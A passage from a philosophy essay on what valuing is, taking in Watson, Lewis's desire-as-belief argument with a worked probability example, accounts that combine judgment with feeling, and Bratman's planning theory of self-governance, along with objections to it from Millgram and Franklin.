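This is close to Watson's original view. Following Plato, Watson held that to think a thing good is already to want it. The appeal of this view is easy to see in deliberation. In his part of the symposium, Smith asks what could motivate a person who judged an option desirable and then said that she did not care whether her actions were desirable. It is hard to see how an additional desire to do desirable things would help. She would have to arrive at that desire through deliberation too, presumably by judging that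 it is desirable to do desirable things, and her earlier judgment of desirability had already failed to motivate her.

Smith concluded that a person who judges an action desirable either has some motivation to do it or is irrational, so the connection between judgment and motivation can fail. He discussed a passage in which Michael Stocker describes how tiredness, illness, apathy or despair can leave someone less and less motivated to seek what is good, even though she sees as much good to be had as before. On Smith's account, people who are depressed in this way are irrational in the sense that their condition interferes with a connection that would always hold in a perfectly rational agent, just as it may interfere with their ability to draw inferences.

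Other cases involve no such interference. Zhang, in *Does valuing ice cream sandwiches make one a true gourmand and connoisseur*, describes a music lover who took a college course, learned to recognise the distinctive merits of death metal and even went to several concerts. The music lover judges it good, but decides that the headaches are not worth it. It would be odd to call her irrational or to say that she values death metal. Kubala quotes Watson's later admission, in 1987, that his earlier work "conflates valuing with judging good". Watson had come to think that judging something good has no invariable connection with motivation.

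He may have conceded more than he had to, because the music lover judges that a kind of music is good, while Smith was discussing judgments about what it is desirable to do. She does not think she should spend her evenings listening to death metal, so her lack of interest does not conflict with any such judgment. Watson's valuational system produces judgments about what to do, all things considered, and these seem to involve some inclination to act unless something has gone wrong.

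### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

Lewis had a more technical argument against tying desires to beliefs about the good. In *Desire as belief* (1988), he defended the Humean thesis that we are moved entirely by desire and do what will serve our desires according to our beliefs. His opponent holds that beliefs about what is good necessarily bring desires with them. Lewis restated this view as a precise claim about rational agents and tried to show that it contradicts the rules for learning from evidence.

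*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) presents a simple version of the argument. Let A be some proposition, and let G be the proposition that A is good. P is a person's credence, her degree of confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and V is the strength of her desire on the same scale. The desire-as-belief thesis is that, for any rational person,

V(A) = P(G).

If Dana is 70 per cent confident that it would be good for the band to play its new album tonight, her desire for the band to play it has strength 0.7.

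The argument also needs the premise, which Lewis's critics call Invariance, that a person's desire for A stays equally strong when the person learns or supposes that A is true. Under Invariance, Dana should want the band to play the album just as much whether or not she knows that they will.

If desire equals credence in goodness, it must do so after she learns A as well as before. After she learns A, her credence in G is P(G | A), her credence in G given A. By Invariance, her desire has not changed, so

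P(G) = V(A) = P(G | A).

A and G must be probabilistically independent, so learning that the band will play the album must not change Dana's confidence that this would be good. Her beliefs might happen to meet this condition, but a rational person's beliefs must continue to meet it whatever she learns, which is impossible.

Suppose Dana first treats four possibilities as equally likely. A friend who has seen the set list and heard the album then tells her that either the band will play it or it would be good if they did ("A or G"). This rules out only the possibility that A and G are both false, and the other three remain equally likely.

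| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after learning "A or G" |
|---|---|---|
| They play it, and that is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| They play it, and that is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| They do not play it, but it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| They do not play it, and it would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

Before the message, Dana's credence in G was 1/2. It was also 1/2 given A, since G was true in one of the two equally likely cases in which they play the album. After the message, G is true in two of the three remaining cases, so her credence in G is now 2/3. But her credence in G given A is still 1/2, because the message did not affect the two cases in which they play the album. The desire-as-belief thesis now requires her desire to have strength 2/3, and strength 1/2 if she supposes that they will play the album, but invariance requires these strengths to be equal.

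The result does not depend on the particular numbers. As long as Dana is uncertain about both A and G, and does not already know that at least one of them is true, learning "A or G" makes G more likely without changing the probability of G given A. So if she updates her beliefs correctly on this ordinary piece of information, she cannot satisfy the desire-as-belief thesis and Invariance both before and after learning it.

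### Rejecting Invariance

*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* blames the contradiction on Invariance. Lewis was working with Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which measures the desirability of a proposition by how welcome the news of its truth would be. A tautology, such as "either they will play the album or they won't", is no news at all, so Jeffrey gave it a constant desirability, usually zero. He also held that the desirability of the tautology is the average of the desirabilities of A and not-A, weighted by their probabilities:

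V(A) × P(A) + V(not-A) × P(not-A) = 0.

Suppose that hearing the album is worth 10 units more to Dana than not hearing it. If she thinks the chances are even, the news that they will play it is worth 5 to her and the news that they won't is worth −5. If she is already 90 per cent sure that they will play it, the good news is worth only 1 and the bad news −9, since 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9) = 0. Once she is certain that they will play it, the news that they will is worth nothing. Desirability therefore depends on probability, and Invariance is false in the theory that Lewis used. The example gives the tautology a desirability of zero, which Lewis's scale from 0 to 1 does not allow, but the reply requires only that its desirability be constant.

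This answers Lewis's proof, but it makes the thesis harder to use as an explanation of valuing. Dana plausibly stops wishing for the album once she knows that it is coming, but it is much less plausible that she stops valuing it or begins to doubt that it is good. If desire fades with certainty and the judgment of goodness does not, the two cannot always be equal. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* meets this difficulty by letting the content of the proposition "A is good" vary with the agent's beliefs. *Desire Beyond Belief* similarly suggests that Lewis's result no longer holds if "good" is indexical, so that what it picks out depends on the state of mind of the person using it. The word would then express one proposition before Dana hears from her friend and another afterwards, and the rules of updating would not require her credence in the new proposition to be 2/3. This view is consistent,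 but it differs greatly from Plato's idea that reason discovers what is good.

The strict thesis is not very attractive anyway, because it ignores how good things are. Dana may be certain that a biscuit would be good and only 60 per cent confident that a research fellowship would be. If her desires equalled her credences, she would want the biscuit more. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposed that a rational person desires things in proportion to their expected goodness. If the goodness of the biscuit is 1, and that of the fellowship is 100 if it suits her and 0 if it does not, their expected goodness is 1 and 60 respectively. Broome's thesis is consistent with decision theory, and he argued that Humeans and their opponents should both accept it. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* agrees that goodness must come in more than two levels, and rejects every version of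 desire as belief that allows only two.

*David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* argues that Lewis's opponents may also escape his refutation by adopting a version of causal decision theory, which evaluates actions by what they would cause, not by their value as news. They may also reply that the refutation applies only to agents far more ideal than human beings. According to *Absolute value as belief* (2010), Ruth Weintraub had already shown that Lewis formalised a claim no sensible opponent of Hume would make.

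Watson did not assume that people's desires match their values, since his account of unfree action depends on desires sometimes being out of proportion to values. Lewis's proof concerns an exact equality, in perfectly rational agents, between how strongly they desire something and how strongly they believe it is good, so it gives Watson no reason to treat values as desires.

### Accounts that combine judgment with feeling

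Watson's later admission means that he needs to explain what valuing something involves beyond judging it good. Samuel Scheffler's answer has four elements, which Kubala illustrates with the example of opera. A woman who values going to the opera believes that doing so is valuable. She is liable to feel various emotions about it, such as ecstasy at the end of *Götterdämmerung* or disappointment when bad weather cancels a performance. She experiences these emotions as appropriate and is not, for example, embarrassed to find herself in tears. She is also disposed to treat facts about opera as reasons when deciding what to do.

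This explains why the music lover, who has the belief but little of the rest, does not value death metal. It also explains why people value far fewer things than they judge valuable. As Kubala points out, someone can in principle judge any number of things good, but she can be emotionally involved with only a limited number.

Kubala, however, thinks that a person can value something without believing it valuable. He imagines Rafael, who regards professional sport as a waste of time, with overpaid athletes and rivalries that sometimes turn violent. While living in Munich during the 2008 European Cup, Rafael gets caught up in the excitement. He watches matches in pubs, reads up on the German players and is frustrated when Spain score in the final. He isn't ashamed of this, but when someone asks him whether football is a worthy pursuit, he still says no.

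One objection is that Rafael really values the atmosphere, which he could consistently think good because it brings people together. Kubala suggests waiting to see whether he keeps following football after the tournament. Another is that Rafael must believe, deep down, that football is valuable. Kubala replies that the only evidence for this belief would be Rafael's feelings and behaviour, so those would still be the more basic part of valuing.

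The example is convincing about football, but Watson could again distinguish the object from the activity of pursuing it. Rafael denies that football is worthy by some impersonal standard. He may still judge that watching the match is a perfectly good way for him to spend the evening. If he sincerely thought he ought to be doing something else, he would look much more like Dana when she goes to the concert against her judgment.

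Agnieszka Jaworska argued in "Caring and Internality" (2007) that caring about something consists of emotions, emotional dispositions and desires that fit together over time because they concern the same object. For example, someone who cares about a friend is afraid when the friend is in danger and relieved when the friend is safe. Jaworska thought that caring in this way was enough to make an attitude a person's own, even in a small child who cannot yet think about her desires or assess what is worth caring about. If she is right, neither Frankfurt's higher-order desires nor Watson's judgments are necessary for having attitudes of one's own.

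Jeffrey Seidman identified valuing, in Watson's sense, with caring, but added a cognitive element. As Zhang describes Seidman's view, someone who sees a thing as important is disposed to believe that considerations about it are reasons for her. This disposition is more than emotional involvement but falls short of a settled judgment, because a person can be disposed to believe something and resist the belief. For example, she might still care about a former partner but think, on reflection, that his troubles are no longer her business.

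A more recent proposal is that valuings are sentiments. A sentiment here is a lasting disposition to feel different emotions about the same object as its circumstances change. Love, the standard example, may show itself as joy, jealousy or grief. The proposal has a good answer to Lewis, who denied that valuing is a feeling because he thought the feelings involved were too diverse. If valuing is a sentiment, we should expect that diversity.

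The proposal's implications are less clear for people who have stopped feeling much. Jahn and Beck describe Barak, a once devoted partner to Abby who becomes severely depressed after years of strain at work, lost friends and poor health. He no longer responds to what happens in Abby's life or gives her needs special weight, though he sincerely says that he still values their partnership. Jahn and Beck distinguish two conceptions of valuing. If valuing consists in patterns of action, feeling and deliberation, Barak has stopped valuing the partnership. If it is an underlying mental state that normally causes those patterns, he may still value it.

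A defender of sentiments could say that depression is masking Barak's disposition, as padding around a glass masks its fragility. This seems right if he would respond to Abby as before once the depression lifted, and much less so if he would not. Watson's cool-moment test relies on what a person would sincerely say, so it supports Barak's own account of himself. That is an advantage here, but the test would give the same result for a man who had not yet noticed that his love had ended.

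Zhang adds that the elements of valuing have to be connected. In one of her examples, Peta is eating an ice cream sandwich because her friends bet that she would. She also thinks ice cream sandwiches are delicious, but she would rarely if ever buy one. Peter comes every Sunday and wants his ice cream sandwich mainly for the reasons he thinks it good. Both have a favourable judgment and a desire, but only Peter's desire depends on the merits he sees. Zhang thinks that valuing expresses who someone is only when it is also part of how she sees herself, as it is for Petra, a connoisseur who studies the culture of desserts. That seems too demanding for Watson's purposes, since Peter is as much in charge of what he does as Petra is.

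### What survives of the reduction

Lewis was right that valuing something is more than having a belief about it, and that people who value a thing usually want to go on wanting it. But this second-order desire is normally a result of valuing, as it was for the woman learning Greek. People can also have the desire without valuing the thing, as the physician does, and the gardener seems to value something without having the desire. Valuing therefore cannot be defined as a second-order desire, and Watson's view remains distinct from Frankfurt's.

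Scheffler's account is still partly reflexive. A person who values opera experiences her emotions about it as appropriate, which is an attitude towards her own responses. This attitude is not a desire to have those emotions, but is closer to what Frankfurt later called satisfaction, since it consists largely in not being at odds with oneself.

Watson still has to say which part of valuing represents the person. His argument that nobody can dissociate herself from her whole standpoint was about judgments. It does not extend easily to emotions, which he had classed with the appetites because they can persist whatever a person thinks good. If valuing includes emotional involvement, part of it belongs with the appetites, which were not supposed to have any authority. Bratman avoids this difficulty by treating valuing, in the sense that matters for self-government, as a kind of policy.

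Watson should probably base his theory on judgments about what to do and treat emotions as evidence of how far a person has made those judgments her own. This fits Dana when she goes to the concert but still thinks she should work. It is harder to apply when she no longer sees the point of her thesis. She may still think it is respectable research, but feel nothing when a chapter goes well and have no firm opinion about whether to finish it. We cannot infer what she thinks she should do from her opinion of the research, and her lack of feeling might mean that she has stopped valuing the thesis or only that she is exhausted.

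## Bratman's view that self-government runs through plans and policies

Dana may be unsure whether her thesis is worth finishing and still work on it tomorrow evening because that is her plan. Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford, thinks that her plan helps determine where she stands on finishing it.

In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency*, Bratman (2000) identified three core features of adult human agency. People reflect on their motives, form plans and policies that organise their activity over time, and see themselves as agents who begin, develop and complete projects. Frankfurt had built his theory on reflection, but Bratman thought a theory of human action also had to explain planning and the sense of acting over time.

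### What plans do

Bratman distinguishes intentions from even very strong desires. Dana can want to be both at her desk and at the concert at eight o'clock, but she cannot sensibly intend both. Metapsychology's review of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* notes that someone who intends an end must also intend the means to it, whereas a person can dream of something without doing anything about it.

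People need intentions partly because thinking takes time. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) set out a design for the reasoning component of an artificial agent. They noted that the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine its assumptions. An agent with unlimited computing power could perhaps work out the best course of action afresh at every moment, but people and robots can't, so they use plans to limit how much more they have to think.

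A plan can do this while leaving most of the details open. Suppose a woman decides to read a certain book today. Given that plan, she must now work out how to get it. She can think about libraries and bookshops and ignore most of the other things she might do with her day. Her plans also filter her options. If she has arranged to collect her child from school, she need not consider a bookshop that would make her late.

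Plans are subject to three norms: consistency, means-end coherence and stability. Consistency requires that she could carry out all her plans together if her beliefs were true. A plan to spend all her cash at lunch is inconsistent with a plan to buy the book with cash, but not with a plan merely to buy it, since she could pay by card. Means-end coherence requires her to fill in a plan by the time she has to act on it. She can put off choosing between the library and the bookshop, but she must choose before both have closed. Stability requires her to be fairly reluctant to reconsider her plans, because a plan saves her no thought if she reopens it at every opportunity.

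Stability has to have limits, since people make plans without knowing everything that will happen. Bratman and colleagues therefore gave their agent an override, a set of conditions under which it considers an option even though the option conflicts with its plans. If the override is too sensitive, the agent will reconsider constantly, and if it isn't sensitive enough, the agent will ignore important changes. Even a well-designed agent will sometimes dismiss an option that it would have chosen after deliberation. That doesn't show that dismissing it was a mistake, because the agent could have discovered the option's merits only through the deliberation that its plans let it avoid.

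This defence of the norms is practical. In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), Bratman adds that the norms track conditions of self-governance, both at a time and over time. If so, someone whose plans are incoherent is inefficient and also fails, to some extent, to govern herself.

### Policies about what counts as a reason

A policy is a general intention for a recurring kind of situation, such as an intention to have one glass of wine at dinner. Dana's instruction to keep weekday evenings for her thesis probably expressed a policy. Bratman's account of autonomy gives the central role to self-governing policies, which are about what to treat as a reason when deciding what to do, and how much weight to give it.

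One of Bratman's examples is a policy of giving no weight to a desire for revenge. Suppose Ruth has this policy and sits on a promotion panel. One of the candidates is Owen, who once took the credit for her work, and she would love to get even with him. In her view, his excellent research favours promotion by 6 points, and his poor supervision of students counts against it by 4. If she also counted her desire for revenge, at 5 points against, the total would be −3 and she would oppose him. Because her policy gives that desire no weight, the total is +2 and she supports him.

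Ruth can follow her policy and vote either way. If Owen's supervision had been bad enough to count against him by 7 points, she would have opposed him, and her policy would have been just as effective. The policy also allows her to go on wanting revenge throughout the meeting, as long as the desire doesn't influence her reasoning. If she finds herself exaggerating every complaint from his students, the desire is influencing her reasoning and the policy is failing.

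A self-governing policy can also set how much weight a consideration gets, instead of excluding it. Millgram (2013), in *Segmented Agency*, gives the example of a recruitment committee that decides to give great weight to an applicant's field, use affirmative action only as a tie-breaker, and ignore rank. An individual can organise her own deliberation in the same way.

Frankfurt would say that Ruth has a second-order volition that her desire for revenge not move her. Watson would say that she sees no value in revenge, or less than the strength of her desire suggests. On Bratman's view, the important fact is that she has settled how to reason, which she could have done even while suspecting that Owen deserves to suffer a little.

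Only some of these policies represent the person who has them. According to Shemmer's *Self-Governance, Reasons and Self-Determination* (2013), Bratman holds that a person endorses a desire when she has a policy of treating it as reason-giving, the policy does not conflict with her other policies about which desires to treat this way, and she treats it this way or is prepared to. The requirement that her policies not conflict has the same role as satisfaction in Frankfurt's later work. Millgram lists further conditions, including that a policy's content should reveal its real function. He imagines a writer whose policy is not to start until he has sharpened his pencils, made a cup of coffee, read all the relevant literature and reorganised his files. The policy appears to be about careful preparation, but its real function is to put off writing.

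### Valuing as a policy

Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, uses the same idea to explain valuing. In the basic case, a person values something when she has a policy of treating it as a justifying consideration in the practical reasoning that moves her to act. On this account, Dana values her thesis if her policy is to count it in favour of an option when she decides what to do, and her reasoning guides what she does.

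Bratman distinguishes valuing something from judging it good. On his view, a person values only those goods that she gives a place in her reasoning, so the music lover who judges death metal good but gives it no weight in her plans does not value it. The account also fits the case of the woman who feels guilty about divorce against her own judgment, since she presumably has no policy of counting her guilt as a reason.

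Bratman's definition of valuing doesn't include feelings, so he doesn't have to explain why emotions should have any authority. But some valuing seems to consist largely of feeling. Barak, the depressed man who no longer responds to his partner, might still have a policy of giving her needs special weight. If that policy still guided him, he would value the partnership on Bratman's definition. Many people would hesitate to say that he valued it if he followed the policy only out of duty.

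Bratman takes from Frankfurt the idea that self-government involves attitudes towards one's own motivation. His *Autonomy and Hierarchy* (2003) defends a close connection between autonomy and such attitudes, but does not claim that every autonomous act involves them. He takes from Watson the idea that an autonomous person acts on reasoning about what is justified, and does not simply give way to whichever desire she wants to win. He also accepts Watson's objection that second-order desires merely add more competing desires to a conflict. A policy is different because it settles, until further notice, how the person will deal with the competing desires.

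### Building a planner step by step

In "Valuing and the Will" (2000), Bratman reached this account by a method he called "creature construction". He borrowed it from Paul Grice, who proposed in the 1970s that philosophers could learn about the mind by designing imaginary creatures. Grice started with very simple ones, asked what each would need to cope with its surroundings, and added one capacity at a time until the creatures began to resemble us. He meant the method as an alternative to asking what we would ordinarily say about desires or intentions.

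Bratman's series of imagined creatures starts with one that has beliefs and desires and acts on whichever desire is strongest. A more sophisticated creature can consider its desires in the light of what it knows, which weakens some and strengthens others. It still has to decide everything at the last moment, so it has trouble with any project that takes several days. Giving it plans solves that problem. But suppose it can also reflect on its motives, and discovers desires it would rather not act on. Further desires about those desires would give it more motives to manage, whereas policies about how much weight to give its desires would use the capacity for planning it already has. A creature with such policies does something that looks very much like valuing.

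The method explains why Bratman doesn't need to find a special faculty of valuing. It shows only that a creature built this way could govern itself. Millgram notes that Bratman leaves open whether other psychological structures could also make self-government possible.

De Mello Ribeiro (2022), in *Bratman, Autonomy, and Self-Governance*, argues against Bratman that there can be autonomous agency without self-governing policies. Someone who decides each case on its merits, and decides well, seems to be a possible example. Bratman could accept that she is autonomous and still say that most of us are autonomous because of our policies, but his theory would then not explain what she has in common with the rest of us.

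### The charge of circularity

Bratman explains identifying with a desire as having a policy of treating it as a reason. But treating a desire as a reason seems to involve siding with it, which is what the theory is meant to explain. If a person must already side with a desire in order to treat it as a reason, her policies cannot explain what it is to side with one.

Bratman takes up this charge in "Hierarchy, Circularity, and Double Reduction" and responds by explaining the two notions separately. He first describes what it is for a desire to function as a reason, without mentioning where the person stands. A desire functions as a reason when it sets an end that the person seeks means to and weighs against her other ends. A desire can do this even in one of Frankfurt's wantons, which don't identify with any of their desires.

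The second step explains identification as a policy that the desire should function in this way. The explanation is not circular, because Bratman has already described this role in neutral terms. It also does not require the person to have prior beliefs about her reasons. As Shemmer emphasises, someone can treat a desire as reason-giving whether or not she believes that it is.

This leaves the question of who endorses the policy. Bratman wants to avoid positing what *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (Bratman 2017) describes as a little person in the head who pulls the strings. According to Millgram, he therefore suggests that a self-governing policy can be reflexive, meaning that it also endorses its own effectiveness. Similarly, a department might adopt by consensus a rule that procedural decisions require a consensus. Reflexivity prevents a regress, but a bad rule can support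 itself as easily as a good one, so Bratman needs a further reason to think that a policy speaks for the person. His reason is that policies help make someone the same person over time.

The solution also creates a problem. If treating a consideration as justifying just means giving it a certain role in deliberation, Ruth could have a policy of treating anything at all as justifying. If "justifying" means more than that, her beliefs about what is really a reason seem to matter again, and Bratman's view moves closer to Watson's.

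### What judgments of value leave open

Bratman does not return to Watson's view mainly because judgments of value leave too many questions unanswered. In a trivial, everyday case that Millgram notes, a driver going up to San Francisco can take either of two highways, and nothing she values settles which. She has to form an intention and act on it.

Larger decisions can be like this too. Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man in occupied France who had to choose between staying with his mother and leaving to fight with the Free French. Suppose he thinks both options are worthwhile, finds no common measure for ranking them, and decides to fight. From then on, he gives the needs of the Free French a weight in his deliberation that he doesn't give his mother's needs. This is surely part of where he stands, even though he hasn't discovered that fighting is better.

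Bratman also argues, as Mitchell-Yellin reports, that someone who judges a thing to be good is committed to thinking that anyone who disagrees is mistaken. The young man has no such commitment. He need not think that another man in the same position would be wrong to stay at home, and he need not try to persuade others to choose as he did. Similarly, a father does not think that strangers are mistaken when they fail to love his children as he does, yet his love does much to determine what he counts as a reason. For example, he may treat seeing them before school as a reason to get up early. Bratman concludes that a person's practical standpoint, the set of attitudes that settles where she stands on what to do, includes commitments that are not judgments of value.

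Mitchell-Yellin replies on Watson's behalf that Bratman has exaggerated the difference. He separates a commitment about what others should believe from a commitment about what they should do. Someone who judges that a life of meditation is worthwhile must think that people who call it worthless are wrong, but he need not want anyone to take it up, himself included. His only practical commitment is that others should respect it and not, for example, outlaw it. The young man's choice involves the same practical commitment. If his family and friends protested, he would plead his case and expect them to respect his decision.

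The reply also relies on Mitchell-Yellin's view that a person's standpoint includes only the judgments that go with her commitments. These commitments, like valuing in Scheffler's account, also involve feelings and motives. Mitchell-Yellin values the life of an academic philosopher without thinking that someone who chose to meditate on a mountaintop would be making a mistake. His commitment involves judging that philosophy is worthwhile, not that it is more worthwhile than meditation. The father can likewise judge that spending time with his children is worthwhile, and leave it to other parents to judge the same about time with their own children.

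This is a good answer to the argument about other people, because judging something worthwhile demands much less of others than Bratman's argument suggests. It is less successful with the young man's choice. Before he decides, he judges both courses worthwhile, feels strongly about both, and has some motivation to pursue either. So the judgments and feelings that make up commitment to a value are present on both sides. He settles the matter only when he decides to fight. Mitchell-Yellin suggests that rankings of worth may derive from a person's commitments, but a ranking that derives from the young man's decision cannot explain that decision. Watson's theory can identify the candidates for his allegiance, but something like an intention seems necessary to determine which one has it.

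### Shuffling between equally supported options

If a decision can settle what a person's values leave open, it should matter whether the person keeps to it. Suppose the young man decides to stay with his mother, then reconsiders a week later, having learned nothing new, and leaves to fight. Each choice accords with something he values and does not think outweighed, so he seems to govern himself both times. Bratman calls this kind of switching "shuffling" and argues that it reduces the man's self-governance over time, meaning his governance of his conduct across a planned stretch of activity and not only at single moments.

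Changing one's mind is not always shuffling. A law student who means to specialise in criminal law may find conclusive reasons to switch to tort law, and refusing to switch would then be stubborn. She also keeps her larger plan of earning a law degree, so her actions still have a good deal of continuity. The young man might similarly keep a general plan of giving proper regard to his duties of loyalty. But Bratman thinks his self-governance over time is still reduced, because he could also have kept to the more specific plan without acting against his values.

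Bratman now regards an obvious defence of this verdict as inconclusive. The defence is that plans exist to settle questions, so someone who reopens a settled question for no reason defeats their purpose. But perhaps plans exist to settle questions only while the person thinks the balance of reasons strongly favours the plan, and the young man never thought that about staying with his mother.

Bratman therefore relies on a comparison with people who act together. When two friends paint a house together, each intends that they paint it partly through the other's intention. They respond to each other as they work, keep their detailed plans compatible, expect to succeed if neither drops out, and know all this about each other. Bratman finds a similar structure in one person's planned activity, as if the person were acting together with herself. For example, when a woman decides in the morning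 how she will answer certain questions at an evening interview, she intends to act through the intention she will have that evening. In the evening, she intends to follow through on her morning decision, and she fills in the details to suit it.

The comparison is only partial, because what she does in the evening cannot affect what she did in the morning, though much the same is true of people who build a cathedral over several generations. Bratman also rejects the idea that the earlier self strikes a bargain with the later one, because the earlier self will not be there to respond if the later one breaks it.

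The young man who shuffles seems to lack this kind of unity with his earlier self, but it isn't obvious how much he has lost. If he changes course once and then fights for four years, most of his life shows all the unity that Bratman describes. The loss is clearer in someone who changes course every week, since he will neither look after his mother nor do the Free French much good.

Bratman adds that planners typically have self-governance over time as one of their ends, which gives them a reason to keep to the earlier decision. Whether this reason is decisive depends on how the options compare. In the fourth variant of Dana's case, she thinks her thesis and her music are exactly equal in worth. Any further consideration should then break the tie, so if she cares at all about governing herself over time, she has reason to stay with the thesis. The young man's options are non-comparable rather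 than equal, so a small addition to one side need not make it the better option. His reasons may therefore not require him to stay with his mother, even if he cares about governing himself over time.

### Doubts about a single structure

Bratman's *Structures of Agency* (2007) collects many of the essays in which he developed this theory. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews admired its economy but doubted whether a self-governing policy could fill every role Bratman gave it.

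One doubt concerns the difference between reflective and unreflective reasoning. Ruth might reason reflectively that she wants revenge, that opposing Owen would give her revenge, and therefore that she will oppose him. Or she might reason, without thinking about her desires, that revenge is a justifying consideration and that opposing Owen would achieve it. Watson had stressed that most deliberation is of this unreflective kind. Bratman claimed that a policy against treating the desire for revenge as a reason would exclude both pieces of reasoning. The reviewer could not see how, because the first relies on a fact about what Ruth wants and the second on a supposed fact about revenge. Even if she accepts that revenge is justified only because she wants it, she isn't counting her desire as a reason when she reasons in the second way.

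Ruth could have a broader policy that gives no weight to revenge or to her desire for it. That would protect Owen well enough. It would also make the theory less neat, because the part of the policy that governs her everyday reasoning would no longer be about her desires, and the link with Frankfurt would be weaker. Bratman could answer that the policy is still about her own deliberation, which is reflective enough for his purposes. The reviewer suggests dropping the assumption that a single structure explains reflection, valuing and autonomy, and allowing that several structures may serve different functions. This seems right, and Bratman could accept it with little change to his view, because he has never claimed that his model is the only possible one.

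The other doubt is harder to answer. Bratman's account allows people to value things that their beliefs about value do not single out, as the young man does. The reviewer asks whether it also allows them to value things in ways that conflict with those beliefs. A parent may believe that the welfare of two other children objectively matters more than the welfare of her own child, yet value her own child's welfare more. Most people would not call her irrational. On Bratman's account, she has a policy of giving her child's welfare more weight, but it is unclear why that policy is rational, given what she believes.

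One answer is that her belief is about what matters from an impersonal point of view, while her policy is about how she should deliberate as this child's parent. She can consistently think that the other children's welfare matters more and that she should put her own child first. If so, her policy agrees with her all-things-considered judgment about what to do, which is what Watson's valuational system produces. This answer would not help a parent who had a policy of favouring her own child but thought that, all things considered, she should help the other two. Her policy would look like a settled form of weakness of will. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that people can form intentions against their better judgment and feel alienated from the resulting actions, and there is no obvious reason why the same could not happen with policies.

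Millgram raises a related worry about policies that don't conflict with a person's beliefs but get too little support from them. He thinks a policy is not really someone's own unless she believes that the things it treats as reasons really are reasons. He compares the case of a professor whose department has resolved to ignore candidates' strengths in history when hiring. She may follow the rule scrupulously in every discussion and still feel that she is playing a part. Bratman's policies are supposed to settle what a person's values leave undecided, so they will often be partly arbitrary, and Millgram asks why the person should not feel the same way about them.

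The worry is strongest for a policy that excludes something the person is sure is a reason, as the professor's does. It is weaker for Sartre's young man, who believes that the needs of the Free French are a reason to fight and whose policy only adds to the weight he gives them. He does not need to pretend, although he could just as honestly have given more weight to his mother.

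## Why a policy should speak for the person

Watson's complaint that second-order desires only add to the conflict can be made about policies too. Ruth's policy of giving no weight to revenge and her desire for revenge are both attitudes of hers. If the policy settles where she stands on Owen's promotion and the desire does not, Bratman has to explain why. He calls an attitude's standing to speak for the person who has it "agential authority", and he traces it to what makes someone the same person over time.

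### From personal identity to authority

John Locke thought that a woman is the same person as the girl she once was because she has the girl's memories. Many of his modern followers also count other psychological links, such as that between deciding to do something and later doing it. Bratman brought this idea into his theory in 2000. His argument, including a condition he stresses in later work, has four steps.

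1. A person persists over time through psychological continuities and connections of this broadly Lockean kind.
2. Plans and policies have the function of creating these continuities and connections, because they refer back and forth across time.
3. Attitudes with that function have a claim to speak for the person.
4. They settle where she stands on a question only if they are coherent enough to give a clear answer to it.

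The woman preparing for her evening interview illustrates the second step, since her morning decision and her evening intention refer to each other. Bratman holds that plans made at different times normally do this, at least implicitly.

Beliefs and ordinary desires can last as long as intentions. Dana has believed since childhood that Paris is the capital of France, and she has liked chocolate even longer. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Structures of Agency* explains that Bratman accepts that such attitudes provide as much continuity as intentions do. He thinks they lack connectedness, which requires a mental state to refer, because of its role, to the same person at another time. Memory has this feature because remembering an experience involves remembering having had it oneself. An intention to do something later also has it, because it refers to the agent who will carry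 it out. Dana's belief about Paris doesn't refer to her, and when she wants chocolate tomorrow she won't be carrying out today's desire for it.

Memories also show that connectedness is not enough for authority. Dana's memory of failing an exam ties her to her past, but it doesn't settle where she stands on anything. This is no problem for Bratman, because he bases authority mainly on an attitude's role in organising practical thought and action over time, and treats Lockean ties as part of how it does so. For the same reason, he gives more authority to a general policy than to an intention about a single occasion, which organises only what the person is doing now. Millgram compares self-governing policies to a spine running through a person's life. She decides something today because of what she decided yesterday, and she decided that because of a much older policy about what to count as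 a reason.

The argument relies on the ideas that policies help make someone the same person over time and that they organise what she does. The two ideas are easy to confuse, and most of the objections count more against one than the other.

### Ties that a person disowns

Christopher Franklin, in *Bratman on Identity over Time and Identification at a Time* (2016), argues that the strategy of grounding identification at a time in identity over time has no merit. He mainly objects to the third step. He accepts the first for the sake of argument, although he notes that psychological theories of personal identity face serious objections.

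Franklin's counterexample is Frankfurt's unwilling addict. A desire that it rain tomorrow creates no Lockean psychological ties, because it is only about the weather. But the addict's desire to inhale cocaine is about his own action, and desires by nature dispose people to act. Franklin concludes that this desire does create Lockean ties, even though the addict is alienated from it. So creating such ties can't be enough for an attitude to speak for someone.

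Bratman's second step gives him a partial answer. A craving may link an addict's present to his future, but only as a side effect, whereas the function of plans is to coordinate the two. This distinction may not hold. Bratman cites Sydney Shoemaker's observation that psychological continuity is just a person's mental states performing their functions over time. Desires have functions too, and one of them is to get people to do things later.

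Even if the distinction holds, the difficulty about alienation remains, because people can also be estranged from their policies. In the third variant of her case, Dana has kept her weekday evenings free for eight months but no longer sees the point of her thesis. Her policy meets all the requirements of the second step, since it has shaped her weeks and each evening's work has referred back to it, but it still feels to her like somebody else's rule.

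Bratman requires that the person be satisfied with a policy, meaning that it doesn't conflict with her other policies. This doesn't obviously exclude Dana's policy, since she may have no rival policy and may simply have lost faith in the one she has. Franklin argues that the requirement is also too strict. He imagines Kevin, who is torn between giving his summer to philosophy and giving it to his family. In a moment of awakening, Kevin judges that, all things considered, he should give it to his family, and he decides to do so. He seems to determine his own action, although he is not satisfied with any policy that supports it.

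Franklin argues that Bratman can't say Kevin identifies with the desire to be with his family by deciding to act on it, because Bratman needs an attitude that Kevin already identified with and that helped cause the decision. Franklin thinks a theory like Bratman's must find such an attitude behind every self-determined action, without ever choosing one from which the agent is alienated. He argues that Bratman can't do both, because the theory includes the addict's craving if an attitude only has to create ties, and leaves out Kevin if satisfaction is also necessary.

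Bratman responded in *A Planning Theory of Self-Governance* (2017), partly by developing a brief reply he had made three years earlier to another critic, R. Jay Wallace.

### Whether the person must believe she has good reason

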